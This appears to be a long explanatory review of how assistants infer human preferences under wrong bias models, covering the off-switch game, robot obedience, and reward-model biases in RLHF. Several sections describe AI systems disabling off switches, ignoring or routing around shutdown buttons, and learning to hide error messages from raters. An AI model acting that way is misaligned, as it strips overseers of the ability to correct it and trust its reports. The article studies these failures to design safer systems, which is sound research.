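- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards what it learned and treats every value as open.
- For irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple on the table, it assumes a value near zero.

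The most informative questions are then mostly about the neglected features. The robot shows two possible movements that differ in how close they come to people and asks which is better. It can also say what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

In simulation, the adjusted beliefs improved the robot's performance over standard active learning by an average of 13% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted beliefs and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more. The researchers told participants what the robot's goals should be and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find the gaps in someone's own preferences.

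The explanations also had a drawback, because someone who concentrates on a single feature shows how they feel about it but not how they would trade it off against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose quickly and then declined as the questions continued. If the robot wrongly classifies a feature the person taught well as neglected, it also discards good information and has to ask for it again.

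Choosing questions this way can make a wrong model of the person harder to detect. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows that when the assumed model is wrong, choosing questions for how informative they are can itself distort the results, and that the distortion is smaller for models that expect noisier answers. For example, an assistant that considers only Ann's and Ben's explanations for Cara's lunches will always prefer the question about the tart. Cara answers it exactly as Ben would, so the assistant becomes more and more certain that she has present bias. If it sometimes asked about next week's lunch, which looks only half as informative, it would find that she fits neither explanation.

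## What should an assistant do when its model may be wrong?

An assistant with the wrong model of a person does less damage if the person can overrule it. But an assistant that expects the person to decide badly has less reason to allow this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this conflict in a game with a single decision.

### The value of letting a person say no

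In the game, an assistant is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer* by announcing the action and letting the person either approve it or switch the assistant off.

Suppose the assistant thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 2 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth 1.2, because the action goes ahead only when it helps. A person who errs with probability q blocks some helpful actions and approves some harmful ones:

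value of deferring = 0.6 × 2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 2 × q = 1.2 − 2q

Deferring is better than acting at once if q is below 0.4. An assistant that believes q is 0.45 expects only 0.3 from deferring, so it acts. If q is really 0.1, deferring would have been worth 1.0, so the person loses 0.6 on average. The assistant saw no reason to accept correction because it overestimated the person's bias.

The same arithmetic works for any confidence above 50%, as long as the possible gain and loss are equally large. The assistant should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60% confidence, it should defer if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 95% confidence, only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

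Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. But if the assistant is certain of the action's value, any chance of human error is a reason not to defer. Not deferring is sometimes sensible. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

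They also derive a formula for an assistant whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how much the person's chance of approving the action rises, on average, with each extra unit of value, and C is the chance that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because the person's decision depends on the action's value. The second is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. If S is zero or negative, deferring isn't worthwhile, however uncertain the assistant is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error.

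A wrong bias model can make an assistant both too confident in itself and too doubtful of the person. The assistant that wrongly assumes Ann has a present-bias factor of 0.5 is almost certain, after thousands of lunches, that cake is worth 6 to her and salad 10. It could ask her before ordering the salad, but it predicts that she would insist on cake 73.1% of the time and that she would lose 4 each time. It therefore calculates that asking would lose her an average of 2.92 per lunch. In fact, letting Ann decide would reduce her average loss from 1 per lunch to 0.27. If she complains about the salad, the assistant learns nothing, because it already expected her to complain.

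Making the assistant less certain would help, but too much uncertainty would make it less useful. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less able to pick good actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the assistant in their game can learn only from the person's decision. An assistant with other sources of information might disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

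### When disobeying orders helps

An assistant that always obeyed would never override Ann, but it would also carry out every mistaken order she gave. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much worse off obedience can leave a person. In its model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot infers the person's reward function from the orders so far, then either follows the latest one or does something it expects to be better.

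If the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the reward function does at least as well, on average, as always obeying. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, the robot follows fewer orders as it learns, until it follows only those that are best for the person. When the person is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying but takes longer to learn what the person wants.

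These gains can turn into losses if the model is wrong. An error in β can mislead the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over many reward functions, but it does no harm to a simpler robot that acts on the single reward function that best explains the orders.

Leaving out something the person cares about is more serious than including something irrelevant. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and eventually gained as much as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

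They also propose testing for missing features by looking for orders that the robot can't explain. Suppose a café sells a dish in three sizes, and each step up adds the same amount of food and the same amount to the price. If the robot assumes a fixed trade-off between food and money, the medium portion can never be the single best choice. Someone who orders it must care about something else, such as whether it contains nuts.

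The robot begins by obeying a fixed number of orders, ten in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. This is almost always the case when the robot's list of features is complete, so if the actions often differ, the robot keeps obeying. This test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the list was complete.

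The test wouldn't detect Ben's present bias, however. A robot that doesn't model present bias can explain his orders by assuming that he likes cake. It would pass the test, stop taking orders and serve him cake every day, which is worse for him than ordering for himself.

### Uncertain about the wrong thing

The argument for deferring also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the assistant considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can break this assumption. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

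In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest, and the system doesn't initially know which kind of person it is helping. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the system calculate the −50 as +54. A system with this error is still uncertain about the person, but it calculates that the risky action is better for both kinds, so no order can change what it does. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, which is too little to make up for this.

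A shutdown button helps only if the system must obey it. Given the choice, a faulty system would ignore the button, because it calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth nothing. With a button the system must obey, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the system starts the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

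Even this fails if the system can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button. A faulty system favors that route because someone might press the button. Designers could give the system a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to gain from continuing. Carey shows that this works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the system's reward, but not if it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the system can use the button's parts for something else.

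Carey says that wrong initial beliefs and wrong discount rates can cause similar problems. The assistant that fixes Ann's present-bias factor at 0.5 has one of these problems. It may be unsure how much she enjoys cake, but it never considers that she might be choosing well.

Carey also criticises the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a robot's software records two different actions as the same action. The robot watches the person always take the better one, predicts this perfectly and so passes the test, but then takes the worse one itself. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown commands. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even when the rest of the system has serious errors. The system would also need some incentive to keep the module.

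### Making correction depend less on the model

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, change what a system assumes about preferences while trying to keep the uncertainty that makes deferring worthwhile. They prove that if a person makes mistakes, a system will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A network that gives only its best estimate doesn't meet this condition. Carey's faulty system shows that meeting the condition isn't enough to keep a system under supervision.

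Some apparent mistakes come from forcing people to choose. Suppose someone can't rank visiting a sick friend against going to a child's concert. If an assistant keeps asking for an answer, the person may choose the visit one day and the concert the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes every pair of options has a ranking will treat such a person as irrational. In the off-switch game, this apparent irrationality raises the system's estimate of q and makes it more likely to override the person. They propose allowing *incomplete preferences*, so that the person can say neither option is better and the system doesn't count the reversal as an error.

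For shutdown commands, they propose a *lexicographic* preference, which ranks options first by whether they obey the command and then by how well they accomplish the task, so no gain on the task can compensate for disobeying. An assistant with this preference doesn't compare 0.4 with 1.2 − 2q after someone tells it to stop, so a wrong belief about q can't make it disobey.

An assistant that follows this rule cannot ignore a mistaken shutdown command, including the toddler's. The rule also covers only commands that designers have put in the top rank. If Ann objects to her salad without shutting the assistant down, the assistant still has to decide whether her objection reflects a preference or a bias. The ranking itself must also be free of errors like the one in Carey's example.

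Lazarski and Fisac instead change how an assistant interprets a person's actions. In their block-building example, a robot that starts out too sure of the wrong shape finishes that shape whatever the person does. If the person puts the next block on top, the robot adds one at the side, and vice versa.

Suppose the robot gives the right shape a 25% chance. Someone who wants that shape has to put the block at the side, while someone who wants the other shape could put it in either place. A block at the side therefore raises the chance of the right shape only to 40%. But a robot that expects the person to communicate through their moves can conclude that they want the right shape, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, where it fits only that shape.

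Not everyone is trying to communicate, but Lazarski and Fisac argue that this approach makes the robot more responsive to the person's actions even if its model of the person is inaccurate. This helps someone who notices how the robot reacts and learns to steer it, but is less reassuring for someone who puts down a block without thinking about the robot. Their proof also covers only tasks in which the person and the robot can independently match each goal to a different action.

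Other guarantees for assistance games require even more of the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant learn to get at least about 63% of the value of the best joint strategy. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows one of the algorithms and the assistant sees the reward after each round.

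### Noticing that no explanation fits

An assistant can also look for signs that none of its explanations fits. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating β as a measure of confidence in the model instead of a fact about the person. If someone's behaviour looks irrational, the robot lowers β and makes less definite predictions.

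In their example, a small drone crosses a room where someone is walking to a known destination. Suppose that at each step the person can go straight or sidestep, and that sidestepping is worth 1 less to them. The drone initially gives equal probability to β = 3, where people go straight 95% of the time, and β = 0, where they go straight half the time. It therefore predicts a straight step with a probability of 73%. When the person sidesteps, the probability of β = 0 rises to 91%, and the predicted probability of a straight step falls to 54%. The drone then gives the person more room, without having to identify why they sidestepped. If they start walking straight again, its confidence recovers, because the method gives less weight to older observations.

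Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone flying around them. They compared the method with keeping β fixed at a very low or very high value.

| What the person did | Distance kept by the drone that updated β | Its travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known destination | Similar to the others | Similar to the others |
| Walked around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about | Safer than both others | Faster than both others |
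| Walked to two known destinations, then an unknown one | Similar to the others | Several seconds faster |

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues research on this approach, using hardware acceleration to speed up such predictions.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to learning what a person wants. A robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table. It considers reward functions based on three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop), pairs each function with several values of β, and updates the probabilities of all the pairs together. Bobu and colleagues fix the total size of each reward function so that the robot can compare values of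 β.

The robot inferred the right reward function from both a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup close to the table and a real person's less precise one, with a high β for the first and a somewhat lower β for the second. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the features described, the robot gave all its reward functions about the same probability and inferred the lowest values of β.

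This method works less well for systematic biases, because it can mistake them for noise. Suppose an assistant that knows nothing about present bias sees Ben order equally often at the table and a week ahead. He chooses cake 73.1% of the time at the table and 11.9% a week ahead, or 42.5% overall. If the assistant considers only two possibilities, that cake is worth 1 more than salad or 1 less, its best explanation is that Ben prefers salad and has a β of 0.3. For Ann, who chooses cake 73.1% of the time in both situations, it infers a β of 1.

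The assistant would treat Ben as someone who chooses almost at random, although his choices change in a predictable way. It can't learn from the low β that timing matters. If it had seen only orders at the table, β would have been 1 for Ben too, and it would have had no warning. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing preference for slight noise, especially if it considers many reward functions. They think the only solution is to collect much more input, until no single explanation fits all of it.

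Even when the warning is correct, the assistant has to decide what to do. Fisac's drone can safely keep its distance, although too much caution could prevent it from getting anywhere. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone should stop and ask, while one working on its own near a person could ignore corrections it can't explain. Milli and colleagues instead recommend that the robot obey orders it can't explain.

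Ignoring the correction makes sense if someone bumped the robot by accident, but not if they pushed a cup of hot coffee away from themselves. A low β doesn't distinguish between these cases. Where stopping is safe, asking the person seems better than ignoring or obeying the correction, but it takes their time.

### Choosing the least bad mistake

If an assistant can list several plausible models of a person, it doesn't have to rely on just one. It can use *minimax regret*, which means calculating each action's regret under every model and choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest.

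Suppose the assistant knows that someone eats cake at 73.1% of lunches. They could be like Ann, like Ben, or like Cara, who has no present bias but underrates the salad. They could also be like Dana, who has information the assistant lacks. Dana runs before 73.1% of her lunches. Cake is worth 5 more to her than salad after a run and 5 less on other days, and she always chooses correctly at lunch. She can't predict a week ahead when she will run, so she always chooses cake when ordering in advance. The table shows the average loss per lunch.

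| What the assistant does | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dana | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves cake | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.34 | 4 |
| Serves salad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Takes orders at the table | 0.27 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 0 | 2.92 |
| Takes orders a week ahead | 0.27 | 0.48 | 2.92 | 1.34 | 2.92 |

If the assistant considers only Ann and Ben, taking orders a week ahead is the best of the four policies, with a largest loss of 0.48. If it also considers Cara, serving salad is best, with a largest loss of 1. If it then adds Dana, salad becomes a bad choice, and the two ways of letting the person decide tie for best.

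Minimax regret still depends on a list of models, and adding a model can change the answer. If the list is too short, it gives false security. If it includes every possible reward function, the rule offers little protection, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no strategy can then guarantee regret below half the maximum possible.

The rule also doesn't account for how likely each model is. Suppose nine people in ten are like Ann and the tenth is like Ben, and the assistant can serve only cake or salad. Serving cake would lose an average of 0.4 per lunch and serving salad 0.9, but an assistant using minimax regret would serve salad because its worst case is better. Accepting the higher average loss is reasonable if the worst case is a serious injury, but not for most lunches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named robustness to a whole class of human behaviour as a promising direction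 for the off-switch game.

### Helping without inferring rewards

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens next. The assistant then doesn't need to know which outcome the person wants.

For example, suppose someone in a corridor can turn left or right, but both doors are locked, so they stay in the corridor either way. If an assistant unlocks the doors, the person's choice determines which room they end up in. An observer who had thought both rooms equally likely would know which one after seeing which way the person turned. The assistant's reward measures how much seeing the choice reduces the observer's uncertainty about the outcome, so the assistant learns to unlock doors without knowing which room the person prefers.

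The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It records what happens as the person and the assistant act together.
2. It trains neural networks to estimate how likely each future situation is, both with and without knowing the person's latest action.
3. It trains the assistant by reinforcement learning to make the difference between the two estimates larger.

This avoids the main error in the lunch example, because the assistant doesn't have to decide whether Ann likes cake or has present bias. It would keep both dishes available and let her choose. But it would do the same for Ben, who would keep eating cake at most lunches. If he asked it to hide the cake, its objective would give it no reason to agree, because he would have fewer options. Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest, who hopes someone will move the potato chips, has the same problem.

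Preserving options also does little for people who need to know which option is better. Cara already has access to the salad, but she lacks accurate information about it, which an assistant focused on her options might never provide. Some options are also more valuable than others. An assistant that can't preserve them all has to decide which ones matter, so it still needs to work out what the person wants.

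### When good advice makes things worse

An assistant that gives advice instead of acting can still do harm, even though the person can reject the advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that suggesting the best actions for a task can leave someone worse off than no help.

In the paper's example, a user can take a safe option worth 0.5 or continue to a second choice between outcomes worth 1 and −1. An inexperienced user acting alone takes the safe option, and would pick at random if they reached the second choice. The best plan is to continue and then choose the outcome worth 1, so an assistant that considers only the task suggests both steps.

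Suppose the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. If they continue, they accept the second suggestion with probability α and get 1. Otherwise they choose at random, for an average of 0. Continuing is therefore worth α, and the whole plan is worth

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α

| Chance of accepting each suggestion | Value with the best plan as advice | Value with no advice |
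|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A user who accepts less than half of the advice is better off with no advice, because the assistant may persuade them to give up the safe option and then fail to guide them through the risky part.

Dieckow and Murena propose that the assistant plan for what the user will do after each suggestion. It assumes the user will follow a suggestion with probability α and otherwise make their own choice, then finds the best suggestions on that assumption. In the example, it would recommend the safe option to anyone who accepts less than half of its advice. Dieckow and Murena prove that if the assistant knows how the user behaves, this method never leaves the user worse off than acting alone would.

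An assistant that doesn't know what kind of user it has starts with probabilities for different kinds. At each step, it samples several, works out the best advice for each, and bases its suggestion on the results. It then updates the probabilities based on what the user does. Dieckow and Murena tested this method with simulated users crossing a grid to reach a target. When users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, the method did much better than suggesting the best route and matched an assistant that already knew the user. When acceptance declined over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its advice for the most important moments.

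The method did worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. In the off-switch game, however, the harm came from trusting the person too little, so neither assuming that people are more reliable nor assuming that they are less reliable is a safe default for every kind of help.

People can also misuse advice they accept. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study people who don't realise that an AI system's recommendation relies on evidence they have already considered. Suppose a test makes a doctor 80% sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the AI system reports the same odds from the same test. A doctor who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure. If treatment is worthwhile only above 90%, the doctor now treats the patient when they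 shouldn't. In Amin and colleagues' model, advice makes decisions worse when the harm from such errors outweighs the value of its new information.

Unlike most assistants, Dieckow and Murena's has access to the correct goal. Their simulated users are attracted to some landmarks and avoid others, but the score depends only on whether they reach the target and how many steps they take, so the assistant can treat every detour as an error. If a real person took the longer route because they liked the view, the same suggestions would steer them away from something they wanted.

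## What does this mean for language models trained on human ratings?

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a reward model to score answers so that the scores predict these picks. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Like the lunch assistant, developers see only choices and have to infer what people value.

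The reward model usually relies on one fixed model of the rater, the pairwise Boltzmann formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score, and β is the same for every rater and every comparison. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' observed choices as likely as possible. The formula accounts for random errors, but not for errors that most raters make in the same direction.

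Suppose two answers contain the same information, but one is twice as long. Raters pick the longer one 60% of the time because it looks as if more work went into it. With β = 1, the reward model will score the longer answer 0.41 higher (the logit of 60%). It would learn the same scores from raters who actually valued the extra length at 0.41.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the language model. Since the longer answer always scores higher, a model that maximises its score would write it every time, rather than 60% of the time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, which limits the effect but doesn't reverse it.

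### Do raters really prefer longer answers?

There is some evidence that human raters favour longer answers, although the effect in the ratings themselves looks small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest bias of this kind in a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards length.

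In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether length itself affects the scores by having a language model pad answers while keeping the content the same. The models they tested chose the padded version in 60.1% of pairs. They repeated the test with lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

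So the reward models weren't simply copying a taste these people shared. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had picked it 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

A likely explanation is that length and lists often accompany useful content in ordinary answers. Raters who want the content will tend to pick longer answers, and the reward model may learn to reward length. If someone then makes an answer longer without adding content, the reward model still scores it higher, even though people don't prefer it. In that case the raters have no bias, and the reward model has learned the wrong preference from their choices. We can't distinguish this from a real bias towards length using the ratings alone.

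Reward models differ in whether they favour long answers. In a test described in *PIKA* (2025), with five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems. One of them picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of these picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. A developer who assumed that all five favoured length, and lowered the scores of long answers, would probably make those four worse.

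Corrections for length are bias models too. For example, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the score as the sum of a quality term and a length term:

r = quality + ρ × length

The method separates out the length term so that the reward model can score answers mainly on quality. But some prompts call for detail, and there the length term may remove something that raters sincerely wanted, which would be the same mistake the assistant makes when it serves Ann salad. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests in which two other length corrections lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

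Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague answer is marked as the worse one. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their method also assumes that these features are faults, but they could at least check that assumption against what people chose.

### Giving each rating its own β

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace the constant β with a separate value for each comparison. A second language model, called the judge, reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's pick. It estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the pick. The method then sets

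β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With the values used for the larger of their two datasets, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The reward model learns almost nothing from a pick with a β near 0.

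Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that psychologists and AI researchers designed to provoke biases. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

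The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each training question, the researchers created four comparisons, labeling the biased answer as better in three and the unbiased answer as better in one. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train the language model Mistral-7B, and tested the trained model on 2,900 new questions. They also tried other ratios of biased to unbiased labels. The table shows how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer.

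| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Fixed β = 1 | β set with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, standard training almost eliminated unbiased answers, while the new method raised their share above 42.4%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a value of 1, and neither did random values.

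No fixed β could work, because changing its value changes only the size of the biased answer's lead. If three out of four labels favour that answer, it scores higher by ln 3, or 1.1, when β is fixed at 1, and by 11 when β is fixed at 0.1.

Using a separate β for each label can change which answer wins. When the two answers have nearly equal scores, each label raises the score of the answer it favors, relative to the other, in proportion to its β. With three biased labels against one unbiased label, the unbiased answer therefore wins if each biased label's β is less than a third of the unbiased label's. If the judge gives the biased picks a D of 0.6 and the unbiased pick a D of 0.2, the unbiased answer scores 5.6 higher than the other.

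The method must also account for the answer the rater chose, not just the question. Horter and colleagues tested a version in which β depended only on how likely a question was to provoke a bias. On their smaller dataset, it produced 9.4% unbiased answers, about the same as a fixed β, because it lowered β equally for biased and unbiased labels. A version that took the chosen answer into account produced 54.6%.

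That smaller dataset, BRU, contains 205 questions, only 21 of them for testing. In the main experiment, the method improved on the untrained model's BRU score by 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The CogBias result is much stronger, and it also held for a second language model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The training didn't significantly reduce Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

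### Who decides that a rating is biased?

Horter and colleagues constructed the labels in these experiments instead of collecting them from human raters, so they knew which labels were wrong. Each question also came with an answer they could treat as unbiased. The results show that the method can recover a known answer from labels that are wrong in a known way, but not that it can tell a bias from a sincere preference, because nobody sincerely preferred the biased answer.

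Most of the information about which answer was right came from the judge, since most of the labels were wrong. The judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time across all the biases. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's picks, so it isn't clear how much the simulated ratings contributed.

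For each bias, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the judge's scores consistently pointed the wrong way, and reversed them if they did. They chose k and θ to separate biased from unbiased picks as well as possible on validation questions. A developer could do this for probability puzzles, but there is no answer key for how much detail or sympathy people want.

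Even a nearly random judge did no harm, which Horter and colleagues found encouraging. But with three biased labels for every unbiased one, a fixed β already gave only 1.8% correct answers, so the judge could hardly have made things worse. They also added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and calculated that the new values of β would still help more than they hurt, but they did not retrain the models with those values.

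A mistaken judge could do much more damage to ratings that were already sound. Suppose three raters out of four prefer an answer that encourages someone to finish a long novel they are halfway through, perhaps because these raters think the ending is worth reading. A judge looking for the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the habit of continuing something only because one has already invested in it, might give their picks a D of 0.6 and the fourth rater's a D of 0.2. The reward model would then score the fourth rater's answer 5.6 higher than theirs.

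The judge is therefore itself a bias model, because the method assumes that raters' errors go in whatever direction the judge detects. The judge can also miss biases. If it overestimates people's rationality, as the 2024 models that Liu and colleagues tested did, it might set D too low and leave β too high.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability, but less so for disputed cases like the Allais paradox.

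### Do raters judge outcomes or decisions?

The standard rater model also has to assume what raters are comparing, which matters when the behaviour takes several steps, as in two video clips of a robot. Most algorithms assume that raters prefer the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that raters instead judge how good the robot's decisions were.

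Suppose a vehicle is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that raters will be evenly split. Knox and colleagues use a different quantity, which one could call the clip's *shortfall*:

shortfall = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

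The value of a position is the best total reward available from there, which is −5 at the start. The first clip ends three steps away, so its shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, a rater who judges by shortfall picks the first clip 98% of the time. (Knox and colleagues call this quantity "regret", but it measures the decisions in a clip, not the harm from a wrongly inferred reward function.)

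To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The shortfall model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. These figures are geometric means calculated from the paper's reported prediction errors. The difference is modest, but with small sets of preferences, rewards inferred with the shortfall model more often led to near-optimal driving. With large sets both models did well, although the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, the total-reward model did worse than driving at random.

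Under the total-reward model, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, so a penalty of 1 per step and a gain of 1 per step can explain the same preferences. But a vehicle that gains 1 per step gets the most reward by never arriving. Under the shortfall model, the two rewards predict different preferences because they imply different best routes.

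Using the wrong one of these models isn't always harmful. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens if people judge by shortfall but the algorithm assumes total reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in every situation scores 0 and the others score less, so maximising the total score still leads to the best behaviour. But this is guaranteed only if the scores are exact. If estimation errors make the steps of a closed loop add up to slightly more than 0, the vehicle may raise its total score by driving round it forever.

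The same analysis applies to chatbots, which developers typically train as if the conversation ended with each reply (a discount factor of 0). Suppose a user asks a vague question. An immediate answer is worth 2, while a clarifying question is worth nothing now but leads to an answer worth 5. If raters consider only the immediate benefit, the chatbot will learn not to ask. If they judge how far each reply falls short of the best option, the clarifying question scores 0 and the immediate answer scores −3, so a chatbot that picks the best-scoring reply will ask. Knox and colleagues argue that this second interpretation of ratings removes the need to assume a discount factor of 0. The interpretation depends on raters thinking ahead, and the evidence that people do so comes from a delivery game.

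### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be misled by what they don't see. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The problem may be worse for AI agents, which do much of their work in the background.

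Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, replace the standard rater with one who sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and picks the run with the higher expected value. In their main example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because the user finds out later. When the log shows no errors, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded, and otherwise assumes a hidden failure. A log without errors therefore looks worth

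0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6

With β = 1, the rater prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 99% of the time, although the hidden one is worse. The reward model learns to score hiding the error 4.6 higher than showing it, so the assistant learns to hide errors. The rater's reasoning may have been sensible at first, when hidden errors were rare. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who always knew exactly how the assistant behaved would give correct feedback on average, but they call this unrealistic.

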